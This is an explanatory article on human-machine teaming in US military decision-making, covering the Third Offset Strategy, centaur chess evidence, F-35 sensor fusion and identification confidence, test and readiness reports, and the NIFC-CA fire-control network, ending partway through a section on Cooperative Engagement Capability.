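# Human-machine teaming in military decision-making: the F-35, NIFC-CA and later decision-support systems

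## What it means for a machine to help a commander decide

Human-machine teaming is the general term for people and machines sharing a military task. It covers drones that fly missions with crewed aircraft, and computers that gather, combine and present information so that a pilot, a ship's captain or a general can give an order sooner. A decision-support system is software that collects and analyses data and offers information or options to a person who decides. It is called an AI decision-support system if it uses machine learning or language models. In 2015 the US Department of Defense made this kind of help with decisions a declared aim.

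When a warship's radar picks up an unknown object, the crew must notice it, measure its course and speed, judge whether it is an airliner, a friendly aircraft or an attacker, check what their orders allow, choose a response, such as launching a missile, and carry it out. In the 1970s John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described deciding in conflict as a repeated cycle of four steps, which soldiers call the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide, act. The warship's crew observes when it notices and measures the object, and orients when it works out what the object is and what it means for the ship. The cycle repeats because every action changes the situation. Boyd thought the way to win was to disrupt the enemy's cycle.

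A machine helps mainly with observing and orienting, which can leave the crew more time to choose and act. In a hypothetical case, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second is first detected 50 kilometres away and arrives in 200 seconds. If the crew need 150 seconds to identify it, they have 50 left to choose and act. Software that combines the sensor readings, compares the flight path with airline routes and shows the result on one screen might cut the 150 seconds to 30, leaving them 170. The crew can use the two extra minutes to fire earlier or to examine the object more closely before firing. These benefits are very different, and a claim that a system "speeds up decisions" could refer to either.

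The decide step is harder to shorten. Software can rank the options, but beyond that, deciding faster means either that a person thinks for less time or that a machine makes the decision. Help with orienting also creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Someone who receives a finished label ("hostile") has less reason to go back to the raw signals.

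### The Third Offset Strategy

The idea became US policy between 2014 and 2016 as part of the Third Offset Strategy. In Pentagon usage, an offset strategy makes up for an opponent's strengths with better technology and new ways of organising forces around it, instead of matching the opponent's numbers. Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense and the strategy's chief advocate, gave its history in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), a speech on 14 December at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In the 1950s the United States relied on battlefield nuclear weapons to counter larger Soviet armies. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear weapons, which made that threat hard to believe, so the Pentagon turned to conventional guided munitions, which almost always hit their targets.

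By 2015, Work argued, that second advantage was running out. Russia and China were spending heavily to reach rough parity in guided munitions, so a US force crossing an ocean would face missile salvoes as dense, accurate and long-ranged as its own, along with cyber and electronic attack. Most US combat power sits at home, Work said in *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), so an opponent would also start with more forces near the fight and more time to use them. He saw a preview of such a war in eastern Ukraine, where Ukrainian commanders had reported that concentrated artillery fire hit them within minutes of using the radio.

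If both sides can hit whatever they find, a good deal depends on who finds and decides first. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended adding artificial intelligence and autonomous systems to the "battle network", the linked sensors, command posts and weapons that the United States already had. Work's speech broke this down into five building blocks:

1. Learning machines, which would spot early signs of covert aggression, point intelligence analysts to what deserves a look, and respond to attacks too fast for people.
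2. Human-machine collaboration, which uses machines to help people make better decisions faster.
3. Assisted human operations, such as wearable electronics, head-up displays and perhaps exoskeletons for infantry.
4. Human-machine combat teaming, in which people and unmanned systems carry out an operation together.
5. Network-enabled, semi-autonomous weapons that keep working under cyber and electronic attack, for instance a small bomb that can do without GPS.

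A "learning network" was to connect the five building blocks. In Work's illustration, seven missiles attack a group of ships, and one of them flies high to watch how the ships defend themselves. It reports anything new, a learning machine proposes a change, and the mission commander adjusts the software of the next seven missiles. Work conceded that many people in his department doubted they could perfect and protect such a network. He called the building blocks a hypothesis, and early funding went to wargames, experiments and demonstrations. In the interview with Eliason, he put the new spending at about $25 billion over three fiscal years, in a department with an annual budget of about $600 billion.

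Work distinguished human-machine collaboration, which produces a decision, from combat teaming, which produces an operation. His first example of combat teaming was the Army's Apache attack helicopter and Gray Eagle drone, which the Army designed to operate together. He did not apply this distinction consistently. In December he classed the pairing of the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft and Triton drone as combat teaming, and a car's lane-departure warning as assisted human operations. Two months later, in Breaking Defense's *People, Not Tech*, both were examples of human-machine collaboration. The slip is understandable, since a Triton that shows the P-8 where to look both shares the mission and informs a decision. In *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*, a guide for British and American policymakers, Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguished thinking tasks from tasks in physical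 space, and expected the most advanced systems to do both.

### People at the centre, with exceptions

Work said repeatedly that the aim was to make people more effective, and he argued for this partly on political grounds. He suggested that authoritarian governments see people as the weak link and will drift towards total automation, while a democracy can give good information to junior people who are used to acting on their own initiative. As evidence, he said that the Soviet Union had conceived its own network of sensors and guided weapons as completely automatic, and that Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, had recently predicted fully robotic units that could fight independently. This evidence is thin, because a Cold War design and a forecast don't show what an authoritarian army does with a working system. A ruler who distrusts his officers might just as well want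 a loyal human to approve every launch.

Work's exceptions also blur the contrast. He said in December 2015 that only humans should decide to use lethal force, but that a force under attack at machine speed needs a machine to protect it. Israel's Iron Dome, which defends against rockets and missiles, already calculated which ones would land on empty ground and did not fire at them. Cyber defence also had to be automatic because of the speed of attack, he said, and he later added electronic warfare. He also told Breaking Defense that Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system linking radar, computers and missiles, had long had an automatic setting for heavy raids, in which the computer selects the threats and the number of missiles to fire at each. People would keep control by setting limits beforehand on what the machine may do in its first response.

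A machine with a human in the loop cannot act until a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. Aegis on its automatic setting has a human on the loop as long as somebody can still halt a launch in time. When there is too little time for a person to intervene, having a human on the loop is a formality. Human approval in the loop can also become a formality if automation bias leads people to approve by reflex.

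Work told Eliason that machines might receive authority in mainly defensive situations, but that people would always make offensive lethal decisions, though he added that someone should check again in 30 years. The boundary between defence and offence is not entirely clear, because a defensive missile can kill people if the incoming object turns out to be a crewed aircraft.

### The chess example

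Work usually cited chess to explain why a person with a machine should do better than the machine alone. In London in September 2015, Defense News reported, he said that a human and a machine together would beat both humans alone and machines alone "70 percent of the time". He gave no source for the figure in the printed remarks. In December he cited a 2005 tournament in which two amateurs with three computers defeated grandmasters and machines. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the think tank where Work spoke, had already gone further in *Human-Machine Combat Teaming* (2015), arguing that hybrid teams, or "centaurs", were the best in chess and would be the best in combat too.

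Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire, won an online "freestyle" chess tournament in which entrants could use any help they liked. They had US ratings of 1685 and 1398 and ran four chess programs on three ordinary computers. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), some of their opponents had ratings about 1,000 points higher. They won the final 2.5 to 1.5.

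Work left out that the grandmasters also had computers. The losing finalist, Vladimir Dobrov, played with a strong human colleague and with machines, so the final set one human-machine team against another. The closest thing to a test against machines was the early exit of two Hydra computers with special chess hardware, which ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) called the shock of the event. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion who had started this kind of chess, credited the amateurs' method in a 2010 essay, excerpted in Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, arguing that weak players with a good process had beaten strong players with a worse one. This supports taking care over how people use their machines much more strongly than it supports the idea that adding a person always helps.

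Centaurs kept winning for a while. In June 2007, a 32-processor machine playing alone came first among 112 entrants in the main event of the sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). A team led by the programmer Vasik Rajlich won the final later that month, and the machine finished sixth (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). Shoresh and Loewenstein, in *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), counted eight such tournaments between 2005 and 2008 and found that a centaur team won every one.

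Chess programs have improved greatly since then. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how Edwards won the 32nd world championship in correspondence chess, where the rules allow computer help, with only two more wins than losses. One of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. An early champion had finished with twelve more wins than losses, but strong events now regularly end without a single win. This suggests that human guidance rarely gives a usable edge at the top, since the better-guided side should otherwise win more often. It doesn't prove that the humans add nothing, because both sides have excellent engines and perfect play may lead to a draw.

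Shoresh and Loewenstein tested the idea by simulation. They paired Maia, a chess program trained to imitate human players, with Leela, an engine that had learned only by playing itself. When the two disagreed on a move, a third program, the "manager", chose between them. With partners of similar strength, Maia alone scored 0.40 against a common opponent (1 would mean winning every game) and Leela 0.35, while the best practical manager brought the team to 0.54. The gain shrank with stronger versions of Leela, and in the more unequal teams no practical manager scored higher than Leela alone. A manager with access to the opponent's future replies still improved the score in those teams, which shows that the weaker partner sometimes had the better move, but the practical managers could not identify those moves well enough to benefit.

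Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, a review of chess research, separate two claims that Work's example runs together. Write $P(H)$ for the performance of the human alone, $P(A)$ for the machine alone and $P(H+A)$ for the pair:

$$\Delta_{\text{aug}} = P(H+A) - P(H)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{syn}} = P(H+A) - \max\{P(H),\,P(A)\}$$

A human-machine team shows augmentation if the person does better with the machine than without it, and synergy only if the team also outperforms the better of the two working alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi point out that once the machine is far stronger, a person who overrides its moves has few chances to improve them and many to make them worse, though people may still add value by setting goals and handling exceptions.

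Outside chess the evidence looks similar. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, the pairs beat unaided people by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the pairs did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by the same three researchers, had found this pattern for mostly older systems. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, with only small human checks. Results also varied so widely between experiments that the average predicts little about any particular military system. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which is relevant to system design, although the analysis cannot show that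 the division of labour was the cause.

A decision-support system can be well worth having even without synergy, because the usual alternative is a person deciding without one. But a person and a machine together cannot be assumed to outperform the machine alone, so the case for keeping a person in the loop rests better on how war differs from chess. In war, enemies hide their forces, the rules are open to dispute, and someone has to answer for the dead. Kaushal and colleagues argue that people are better at tasks that depend on context, and machines at tasks that need volume, speed or repetition. This is plausible, but it is based on workshops and existing literature rather than a new experiment.

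### Staffs, crews and pilots

How much a machine can help also depends on who is deciding. A headquarters staff divides the task among many people and usually has hours or days to complete it. Work's example was the air tasking order, the laborious plan that assigns aircraft to targets, which he thought a learning machine might produce faster. Here the machine saves labour and time. The staff has time to check its output, at least in principle, but the person who approves a plan may never have seen the evidence behind it.

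A ship's crew has minutes or seconds to decide. Several people share one picture of the surrounding air and sea, so one of them can notice what another has missed, but a wrong label can mislead them all. The system that produces the picture may also be able to fire. NIFC-CA, a US Navy air-defence network, lets a crew shoot at a target that their own ship cannot detect.

A fighter pilot also has only seconds to decide, usually has nobody alongside to ask, and has to keep flying the aircraft. Work's favourite example of human-machine collaboration was the F-35, whose computers combine data from around the aircraft and show the result inside the pilot's helmet. Such a system saves the pilot attention as much as time.

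## The F-35: combining sensor data for the pilot

The F-35 is a single-seat stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps and for allied countries. According to Route Fifty's *Man-machine combo key to future Defense innovation*, Work told the Reagan National Defense Forum in November 2015 that it was "a flying sensor computer" and would be a "war winner" because the machine helps the human make better decisions. In his December speech, Work said the helmet shows the pilot "three hundred and sixty degrees" of processed information and speeds up operations "by allowing humans to make better decisions faster". He also said the helmet could reduce friction in war but would never reduce chance. In another talk, paraphrased in the Dupuy Institute's *The F-35 Is Not A Fighter*, he said he wanted to rename the aircraft the BN-35, for "Battle Network".

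Work made two claims here. The first is that the aircraft combines data from many sources and shows the pilot the result, which engineering documents can confirm. The second is that pilots therefore decide faster and better, which only a comparison of pilots with and without the combined data could establish.

### From separate displays to one track

In an older fighter, a pilot might see a radar contact 40 kilometres away on one display, a transmitter in roughly the same direction on the radar-warning display, and another aircraft's report of something at 42 kilometres on a third. The pilot has to work out whether these are one, two or three aircraft, and do it again as everything moves, while also operating the sensors. Lockheed engineers wrote in *F-35 Mission Systems Design, Development, and Verification* (Lemons, Carrington and colleagues, 2018) that pilots used to spend "precious minutes"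 setting up radar scans and adjusting their tilt, gain and refresh rate while watching several displays.

Putting everything on one screen only partly solves this problem. Skaff (2013), also of Lockheed, described this approach in many of the later fighters of the previous generation. The pilot no longer has to look in several places, but every sensor and data link draws its own marks, so one aircraft can appear as a cluster of symbols.

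The F-35's designers wanted one symbol per object. A track is a system's running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity, and sensor fusion means combining measurements from several sensors into one track for each object. Lemons and colleagues list five sets of equipment on the aircraft that supply the measurements:

- The radar in the nose sends out radio pulses and measures the echoes. It can also listen silently for other radars, or jam them.
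- The Distributed Aperture System consists of six infrared cameras around the airframe. Each covers 95 degrees, and together they cover the whole sphere around the aircraft. They warn of missiles, track other aircraft and give the pilot a view in the dark.
- The Electro-Optical Targeting System is a steerable infrared camera with a laser that can measure distance or mark a target. Older fighters carry such a camera in a pod, which would spoil the F-35's stealth, so Lockheed put it inside the aircraft.
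- The electronic-warfare receivers pick up transmissions from other radars and work out what kind of radar each one is and where it is.
- The communications, navigation and identification equipment tells the aircraft where it is, connects it to others and handles "identification friend or foe", a system of coded questions and replies between aircraft.

When a measurement arrives, the fusion software first checks whether it fits the track of a known object or might be the start of a new track. Engineers call this step data association. If the software fails to match two measurements of the same aircraft, the pilot sees two aircraft instead of one. If it wrongly matches measurements of two aircraft flying close together, the pilot sees only one, which is probably worse because nothing on the display indicates that there is a second.

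The software then updates the track's position and velocity, along with its covariance, an estimate of how far off these figures may be. Lemons and colleagues give no formulas, but the textbook method weights each measurement by its precision. If two sensors report positions $x_1$ and $x_2$ with typical errors $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and the errors are independent, the combined estimate is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2 + x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

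Suppose the radar measures direction to within half a degree and an infrared camera to within a twentieth of a degree (both figures are invented). At 40 kilometres, these are sideways errors of about 350 and 35 metres. The camera is ten times as precise, so its direction reading gets a hundred times the weight of the radar's, or 99% of the total. The camera cannot measure distance by itself, so the distance comes from the radar. The fused track is more accurate than either sensor could produce alone.

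About once a second, the software also ranks the tracks and checks whether each one is accurate and complete enough. It sends a list of the gaps to a scheduling program, which chooses the sensor and mode to fill them. For instance, if the receivers have picked up a transmitter but its distance is uncertain, the scheduler might point the radar at it. The scheduler also has to leave time to search the rest of the sky.

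In the F-35, software makes most of the choices about where the radar looks, which pilots of older fighters made themselves. If the software ranks aircraft poorly, it may give the pilot detailed information about the wrong one.

F-35s flying together also use the Multifunction Advanced Data Link to exchange tracks, the covariance of each track, identification features and data on the radio signals they detect. This lets aircraft in different positions locate a transmitter together. An older link, Link 16, connects F-35s with other forces. In 2016, an F-35B served as a sensor in a Navy missile test.

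Sharing tracks between aircraft makes data association harder, because an aircraft may receive tracks of objects it is already tracking. Lemons and colleagues call the amount and detail of this incoming data one of the largest challenges in designing the fusion system. The software had to ensure that the displayed tracks were real and not duplicates.

The combined data goes to a touchscreen across the cockpit and to the helmet. The helmet shows flight data and target symbols, and can also show infrared camera images so the pilot can see in directions the airframe would otherwise block. Work's "three hundred and sixty degrees" refers to the cameras' coverage. The helmet display covers 30 by 40 degrees, and the pilot sees the rest by turning their head.

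### How sure is "hostile"?

For each track, the F-35 software also estimates the object's affiliation (such as friendly or hostile), class and exact type, and attaches a confidence to the estimate. To identify a radar transmitter, the software compares the signal measured by the aircraft's receivers with descriptions in a mission data file. Specialists prepare this file from intelligence before the flight, and it covers the radars that the aircraft may encounter.

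An example with invented numbers shows how two uncertain clues can add up to a confident label. Suppose an unknown aircraft is as likely to be hostile as harmless, so the odds are 1 to 1. One sensor gives a reading that is three times as likely to come from a hostile aircraft as from a harmless one. A second sensor gives a reading that is six times as likely. If the sensors are independent, the odds multiply:

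$$\frac{1}{1}\times\frac{3}{1}\times\frac{6}{1}=\frac{18}{1}, \qquad P(\text{hostile})=\frac{18}{19}\approx 95\%$$

If both sensors identify the aircraft by looking up their measurements in the same data file, an error in that file could make both wrong. For example, the file might list a radar as belonging only to the enemy when a neutral air force flies it too. Both sensors would then report "hostile" for either side's aircraft, so their agreement would not help the pilot tell which it was.

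To see how much this matters, let the first sensor report "hostile" for 90% of hostile aircraft and 30% of harmless ones when the file is correct. For the second sensor, let the figures be 90% and 15%. These give the same ratios of 3 to 1 and 6 to 1. With a correct file, both sensors report "hostile" for 81% of hostile aircraft ($0.9 \times 0.9$) and 4.5% of harmless ones ($0.3 \times 0.15$). If there is a 10% chance that the file is wrong in the way just described, the odds become

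$$\frac{0.9\times 0.81+0.1\times 1}{0.9\times 0.045+0.1\times 1}=\frac{0.829}{0.1405}\approx 5.9$$

The probability that the aircraft is hostile is now about 86%, and the chance that the label is wrong has risen from 5% to 14%. The second sensor has added almost nothing, since a reading of 6 to 1 gives 86% by itself. More sensors of the same kind don't help much either. A third sensor as good as the second would raise the naive figure to 99%, but the corrected figure only to 88%. A valid friend-or-foe reply or a look at the aircraft through the targeting camera would be more useful, because neither depends on the file.

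The calculation also assumed even odds at the start. If only one in ten unknown aircraft in the area is hostile, the same two readings give odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, that an aircraft is hostile, even with a perfect file. A pilot may know from the briefing or a recent radio call that airliners are still using the route. The sensors cannot supply that information, so this is one way a person can improve on the machine's answer.

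### What the pilot still decides

The pilot still decides whether to believe the identification, whether the orders allow an attack, which target matters most, and whether to fire, keep watching or leave, so the F-35 has a human in the loop for the use of weapons. Lockheed says the design is meant to return the pilot "to the role of tactician". The division of labour fits that description, because the aircraft does most of the observing and a good part of the orienting.

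Lemons and colleagues describe a rules-of-engagement assistant that lets the pilot set in advance what sensor evidence and how much confidence the system needs before it declares an object's identity. These settings are like the advance limits that Work had in mind for defensive systems, except that the assistant only labels objects and does not fire. It saves the pilot from going through a checklist for every track, but a threshold of, say, 95% is only as reliable as the calculation of confidence. A pilot who sees only the label can't tell whether the 95% came from two independent sensors or from one mistake counted twice.

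The pilot can check what is behind the label by selecting a single sensor and viewing only its tracks. SLDinfo's *The F-35 Combat Systems Fusion "Engine"* (2012) reports that engineers added this control because they worried that test pilots would find it hard to examine one sensor while all the others were contributing. In combat, checking the sensors one by one would use up the time that fusion is supposed to save, so a pilot would probably do it only for a track that already looked wrong.

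### Machine learning came later

Work presented the F-35 as an example of what advances in artificial intelligence would make possible, but the system he praised was largely engineered estimation, in which people wrote the rules for matching measurements, weighting them and comparing signals with the data file. Lemons and colleagues, writing two and a half years after his speech, do not mention machine learning. The system is no less useful as a decision aid for this, but its success is weak evidence for what learning systems can do. The two kinds of system can also fail differently. An engineer can trace a wrong match to an entry in the data file, which is usually harder to do with a trained model.

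In his list of building blocks, Work put the helmet under human-machine collaboration but discussed unfamiliar radar signals under learning machines. He said that when a Navy EA-18 electronic-warfare aircraft met a new signal, the pilot would bring the signal back for specialists to study, and a response might follow some time later. He expected learning machines to deal with such signals during the mission, and mentioned two research programmes, ARC and BLADE, at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

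Lockheed has since tested something closer to this in the F-35. In February 2026, the company announced a flight test called Project Overwatch at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada (Lockheed Martin, 2026). A machine-learning model inside the fusion system distinguished between transmitters that were hard to tell apart and showed its own identification on the pilot's display. The company called this a first for a tactical AI model in flight. Engineers then used an automated tool to label new transmitters, retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the next flight. Because the model learned on the ground between flights, the test still fell short of what Work described.

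Lockheed said the model reduced the pilot's "decision making latency", but it did not say by how much, how often the model was right, or how many flights and transmitters the test included. Trimble's *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI-Trained Fix For F-35 Combat ID* described the test as a company-led demonstration. The model isn't a standard part of the aircraft, and Lockheed said only that the results would inform "potential integration pathways".

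The announcement also called the model's identification "independent". A separate model can catch errors in the existing matching software. But if its training labels come from the same intelligence as the mission data file, a wrong entry can cause errors in both, leaving the pilot with the same 86% as in the example above. Quick retraining would help correct such an entry once someone had noticed it, but it would leave little time to check the new model before a pilot relied on it.

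### Exercises, pilots and combat

The F-35's best-known result is a kill ratio of 20 to 1, or 20 simulated kills for each F-35 lost, at Red Flag 17-1, a US Air Force exercise in early 2017. Lemons and colleagues cite a press report for this figure. It suggests that the aircraft did very well under the rules of the exercise, but it is weak evidence for the value of sensor fusion in particular. The F-35 is also hard to see on radar, and an opponent who can't find it will lose even to a pilot with mediocre displays. The training of the two sides and the other aircraft taking part also affect the score. Isolating the effect of fusion would require flying the same missions with fusion switched off.

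F-35 pilots tend to praise the aircraft. In Lockheed Martin's *Outsight In* (2024), Major Christopher Jeffers of the US Air Force said that the F-35 "knows what you want" and makes a pilot more aware of the battlespace. Pilots are well placed to judge whether a display is easier to use, so their praise should carry some weight. But the manufacturer chose whom to quote, and a pilot who feels well informed may still be acting on a false track.

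The aircraft also now has a substantial combat record. *F-35 proved combat readiness during Middle East deployments, Air Force officials say* (Military Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 two senior Air Force officers praised its performance in Operations Midnight Hammer and Epic Fury. Major General Brian Laidlaw said that the fleet had kept high readiness rates during long and intense operations and had carried out several kinds of mission. Colonel Charles Fallon praised its quick turnaround between flights, which can take 45 minutes. These strengths concern maintenance and versatility, and neither officer gave a measure of how quickly or how well pilots had made decisions.

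### False tracks, resets and late software

Most of the public information about false and duplicate tracks comes from the manufacturer. Lemons and colleagues write that Lockheed used the last few software builds of the original development phase to reduce display clutter. Aviation Today (2018) reported that delivering the promised shared data had been "a rocky endeavor", but that by September 2018 Lockheed and the military were finally happy with the result. Neither account gives a rate of false tracks before or after the fixes.

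Lemons and colleagues report that Lockheed also needed several versions of the helmet to meet the limits for safe ejection and the requirement for line-of-sight accuracy. Accuracy matters because a misplaced symbol makes the pilot look at the wrong part of the sky. The programme replaced the original cockpit screen because pilots had trouble reading its symbols.

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions, should provide an independent view. It finished its main assessment of the F-35 in February 2024 and classified it, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. The Pentagon approved full-rate production the next month. The armed services committees of Congress had the classified report only briefly, according to *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* by the watchdog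 group POGO, which obtained a heavily redacted copy through a freedom of information request.

An annex to that assessment, DOT&E (2024), covers later software. The released version contains hardly any findings under its operational effectiveness headings. It reports that the US services' own test team, whose plans DOT&E approved, had not used statistical methods to design the full-mission trials, so the trials could reveal problems but were poorly suited to estimating how much a feature helps. It also found that new software often interfered with functions that had worked before.

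This was still happening in fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* for that year covers two generations of computer hardware: Technology Refresh 2 (TR-2), which nearly the whole fleet uses, and its replacement, TR-3. The latest TR-2 software, 30R08, was supposed to take three versions but had needed at least 13. Testers filed 17 deficiency reports on it during the year, six of them in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier software. The newest version was more stable, but DOT&E could not yet judge its effectiveness in combat.

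The mission systems, which include the sensors, fusion software and displays, can become so unstable that the pilot has to reset them in flight. DOT&E warned that this "could have severe consequences during combat". A pilot who has handed the matching and sensor control over to the software would suddenly have much less help. Nobody knows how often pilots have to reset the systems, because the maintenance system can't log resets automatically and pilots have underreported them. DOT&E's report for the year does not discuss false tracks, the helmet or mission data files. These may no longer be pressing problems, but the omission doesn't establish that, because the report is a public summary of a few pages.

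TR-3 is supposed to provide the computing power for the next stage. It replaces the main mission computers, the memory and the cockpit display, and many features of Block 4, the aircraft's modernisation programme, depend on it. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found in *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) that Block 4 was more than $6 billion over its original estimate. The Pentagon now expects to finish a reduced version in 2031, about five years after the full version was due. Lockheed was due to begin delivering combat-capable TR-3 aircraft in 2026, three years late.

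In the meantime, Lockheed and the Pentagon agreed on a truncated version of the software so that deliveries could resume. To make the new, faster computer hardware stable, the programme switched off some combat functions that older F-35s already had. By the end of September 2025 the US services had accepted 158 TR-3 aircraft, and DOT&E wrote that none delivered so far was combat-capable. According to Airforce Technology's *Snapshot*, 13 of Britain's 47 F-35Bs were TR-3 aircraft in June 2026, and TR-3 would not be fully certified for combat before 2027.

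These delays also affect how many aircraft are ready. In fiscal year 2025, the US fleet could perform all its assigned missions only 25% of the time, down from 38% in 2021, and at least one mission 44% of the time, down from 67%. These figures come from a June 2026 GAO report, cited in Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). Air Force officials said that late software had left newly delivered aircraft unable to carry out missions, which explained part of that year's drop. They also blamed corrosion and a shortage of parts. The Air Force's F-35As were ready for every mission 28.5% of the time, against a goal of 65%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*. These figures are compatible with the officers' praise, since Laidlaw was describing aircraft on combat deployments, "when properly resourced", while the GAO counted the whole fleet.

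The Pentagon is nevertheless committed to the F-35. In October 2026 it announced a ten-year framework that would guarantee the US services at least 850 more of the aircraft if Congress authorises the deal, according to Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin Says 10-Year F-35 Framework Deal Enables Addition Of 6th-Gen Capabilities*.

### Has anyone measured the decisions?

Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of whether sensor fusion makes F-35 pilots decide faster or better. The kill ratio measures the outcome of whole missions, and readiness rates measure whether aircraft can fly them. Lemons and colleagues come closest to estimating the time saved when they mention "precious minutes", but they were describing the work of earlier pilots and did not time anyone. The classified test report may contain better evidence.

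Work's first claim therefore holds up well. The F-35 combines data from many sensors and aircraft and takes over laborious work that pilots used to do by hand. His second claim is plausible, since a pilot who no longer has to tune a radar or compare three screens should have more attention left for tactics. The amount of time saved is unknown, as is whether pilots use it to check an identification or just to shoot sooner.

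In a fairly simple experiment, pilots could fly the same simulated scenarios with the fused display and with separate displays, while researchers recorded the time from first detection to correct identification, the number of wrong identifications, and what the pilots did next. Some runs should include a bad entry in the data file to test whether anyone notices it. The Pentagon already has a suitable simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment at Patuxent River, Maryland, where testers finished the F-35's initial trials in 2023.

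## NIFC-CA: firing on a target the ship cannot see

Naval Integrated Fire Control–Counter Air (NIFC-CA) is a US Navy network in which an aircraft, such as the F-35, supplies a warship with fire-control data, meaning track data accurate and fresh enough to guide a weapon. The ship's crew can then shoot down an aircraft or cruise missile that their own radar has not detected. NIFC-CA connects aircraft with good radars, a data link, the Aegis combat system and a long-range interceptor called the Standard Missile 6 (SM-6), all of which also work separately.

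### The radar horizon

Radar waves travel in almost straight lines, while the sea curves away below them. On a sphere of radius $R$, the horizon of an antenna at height $h$ is about $\sqrt{2Rh}$ away. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers usually allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is, or about 8,500 kilometres. With heights in metres and distances in kilometres, the horizon is then $4.12\sqrt{h}$ away. A target also has some height, so a radar at $h_1$ can detect a target at $h_2$ out to

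$$d \approx 4.12\,(\sqrt{h_1}+\sqrt{h_2})$$

A ship's radar 20 metres above the water can therefore detect a missile flying at 5 metres only at a distance of about 28 kilometres or less. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives 92 seconds after it comes into view. At 800 metres per second, it takes 35 seconds. A more powerful radar would not help, because the curve of the sea blocks the beam, and doubling the antenna's height to 40 metres would add less than 8 kilometres.

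An aircraft at 9,000 metres could detect the same missile from about 400 kilometres away, which the slower missile would take 22 minutes to cover. In practice the range may be much shorter, since the aircraft's radar has to pick a small missile out of the echoes from the waves. The range is also measured from the aircraft, so if it patrols 150 kilometres north of the ship, a missile from the north might come into view 550 kilometres from the ship, but one from the south only 250.

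The interceptor's range limits what the crew can do with the warning. Suppose the interceptor can reach 200 kilometres and averages 1,000 metres per second (both figures are invented). It takes 200 seconds to fly that far, and the slower missile covers 60 kilometres in that time, so the crew must launch when the missile is 260 kilometres away to intercept it at full range. If the aircraft first detects the missile 400 kilometres from the ship, they have nearly eight minutes to decide before that point. With only their own radar, a crew who decide in 20 seconds will intercept the missile about 17 kilometres out. If that shot misses, the missile is less than a minute from the ship.

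To intercept the faster missile at the interceptor's full range, the same crew would have to decide within 50 seconds. If they took three minutes, they could still intercept it about 140 kilometres out.

### One engagement, step by step

1. An aircraft detects the target. This is usually an E-2D Advanced Hawkeye, a propeller-driven aircraft that flies from carriers with a large radar on its back and radar operators on board. It could also be an F-35.
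2. The aircraft sends its measurements over a data link. The E-2D uses the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which also connects ships with each other.
3. The ship's equipment combines the measurements into a track, which Aegis can use as if it came from the ship's own radar.
4. The crew decide what the object is, whether their orders allow them to fire, and whether a missile is the best response.
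5. The ship launches an SM-6 towards the point where it should meet the target.
6. Fresh measurements keep coming in from the aircraft, and the ship uses them to correct the interceptor's course.
7. Near the target, the SM-6 switches on its own radar seeker and steers itself. The older SM-2 has no radar transmitter for this. It homes in on the reflection of somebody else's radar beam, so a ship or aircraft within sight of the target has to keep a beam on it.

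The data in the third step have to be very recent. Suppose a target flying at 300 metres per second starts a hard turn of about 3 g, while the ship's computer predicts that it will fly straight. The prediction is wrong by only 15 metres after one second, which hardly matters, but by about 1.5 kilometres after ten seconds, when the target may be outside the seeker's view. Enemy ships move much more slowly, so more of the Navy's sensors can supply data good enough for attacking them (USNI News, 2016).

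### Cooperative Engagement Capability

The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University conceived the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) in the early 1970s and described it in *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995). On conventional data links, each ship reports its own tracks and the others try to match them with theirs. With CEC, each ship or aircraft sends out the individual measurements from its radar (distance, direction and elevation), along with replies to friend-or-foe queries. Every ship runs the same calculation on the same measurements, giving more weight to accurate ones, much as an F-35 does with its own sensors, so all the ships should end up with the same picture. If one ship loses a target behind a mountain or in jamming, it can keep tracking the target using measurements from the others.

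This only works if the ships agree on where they are and which way their radars point. An error of a tenth of a degree in one radar's direction shifts the measured position of a target 100 kilometres away by about 175 metres. CEC removes such errors by comparing what different radars measure, a process engineers call gridlock.

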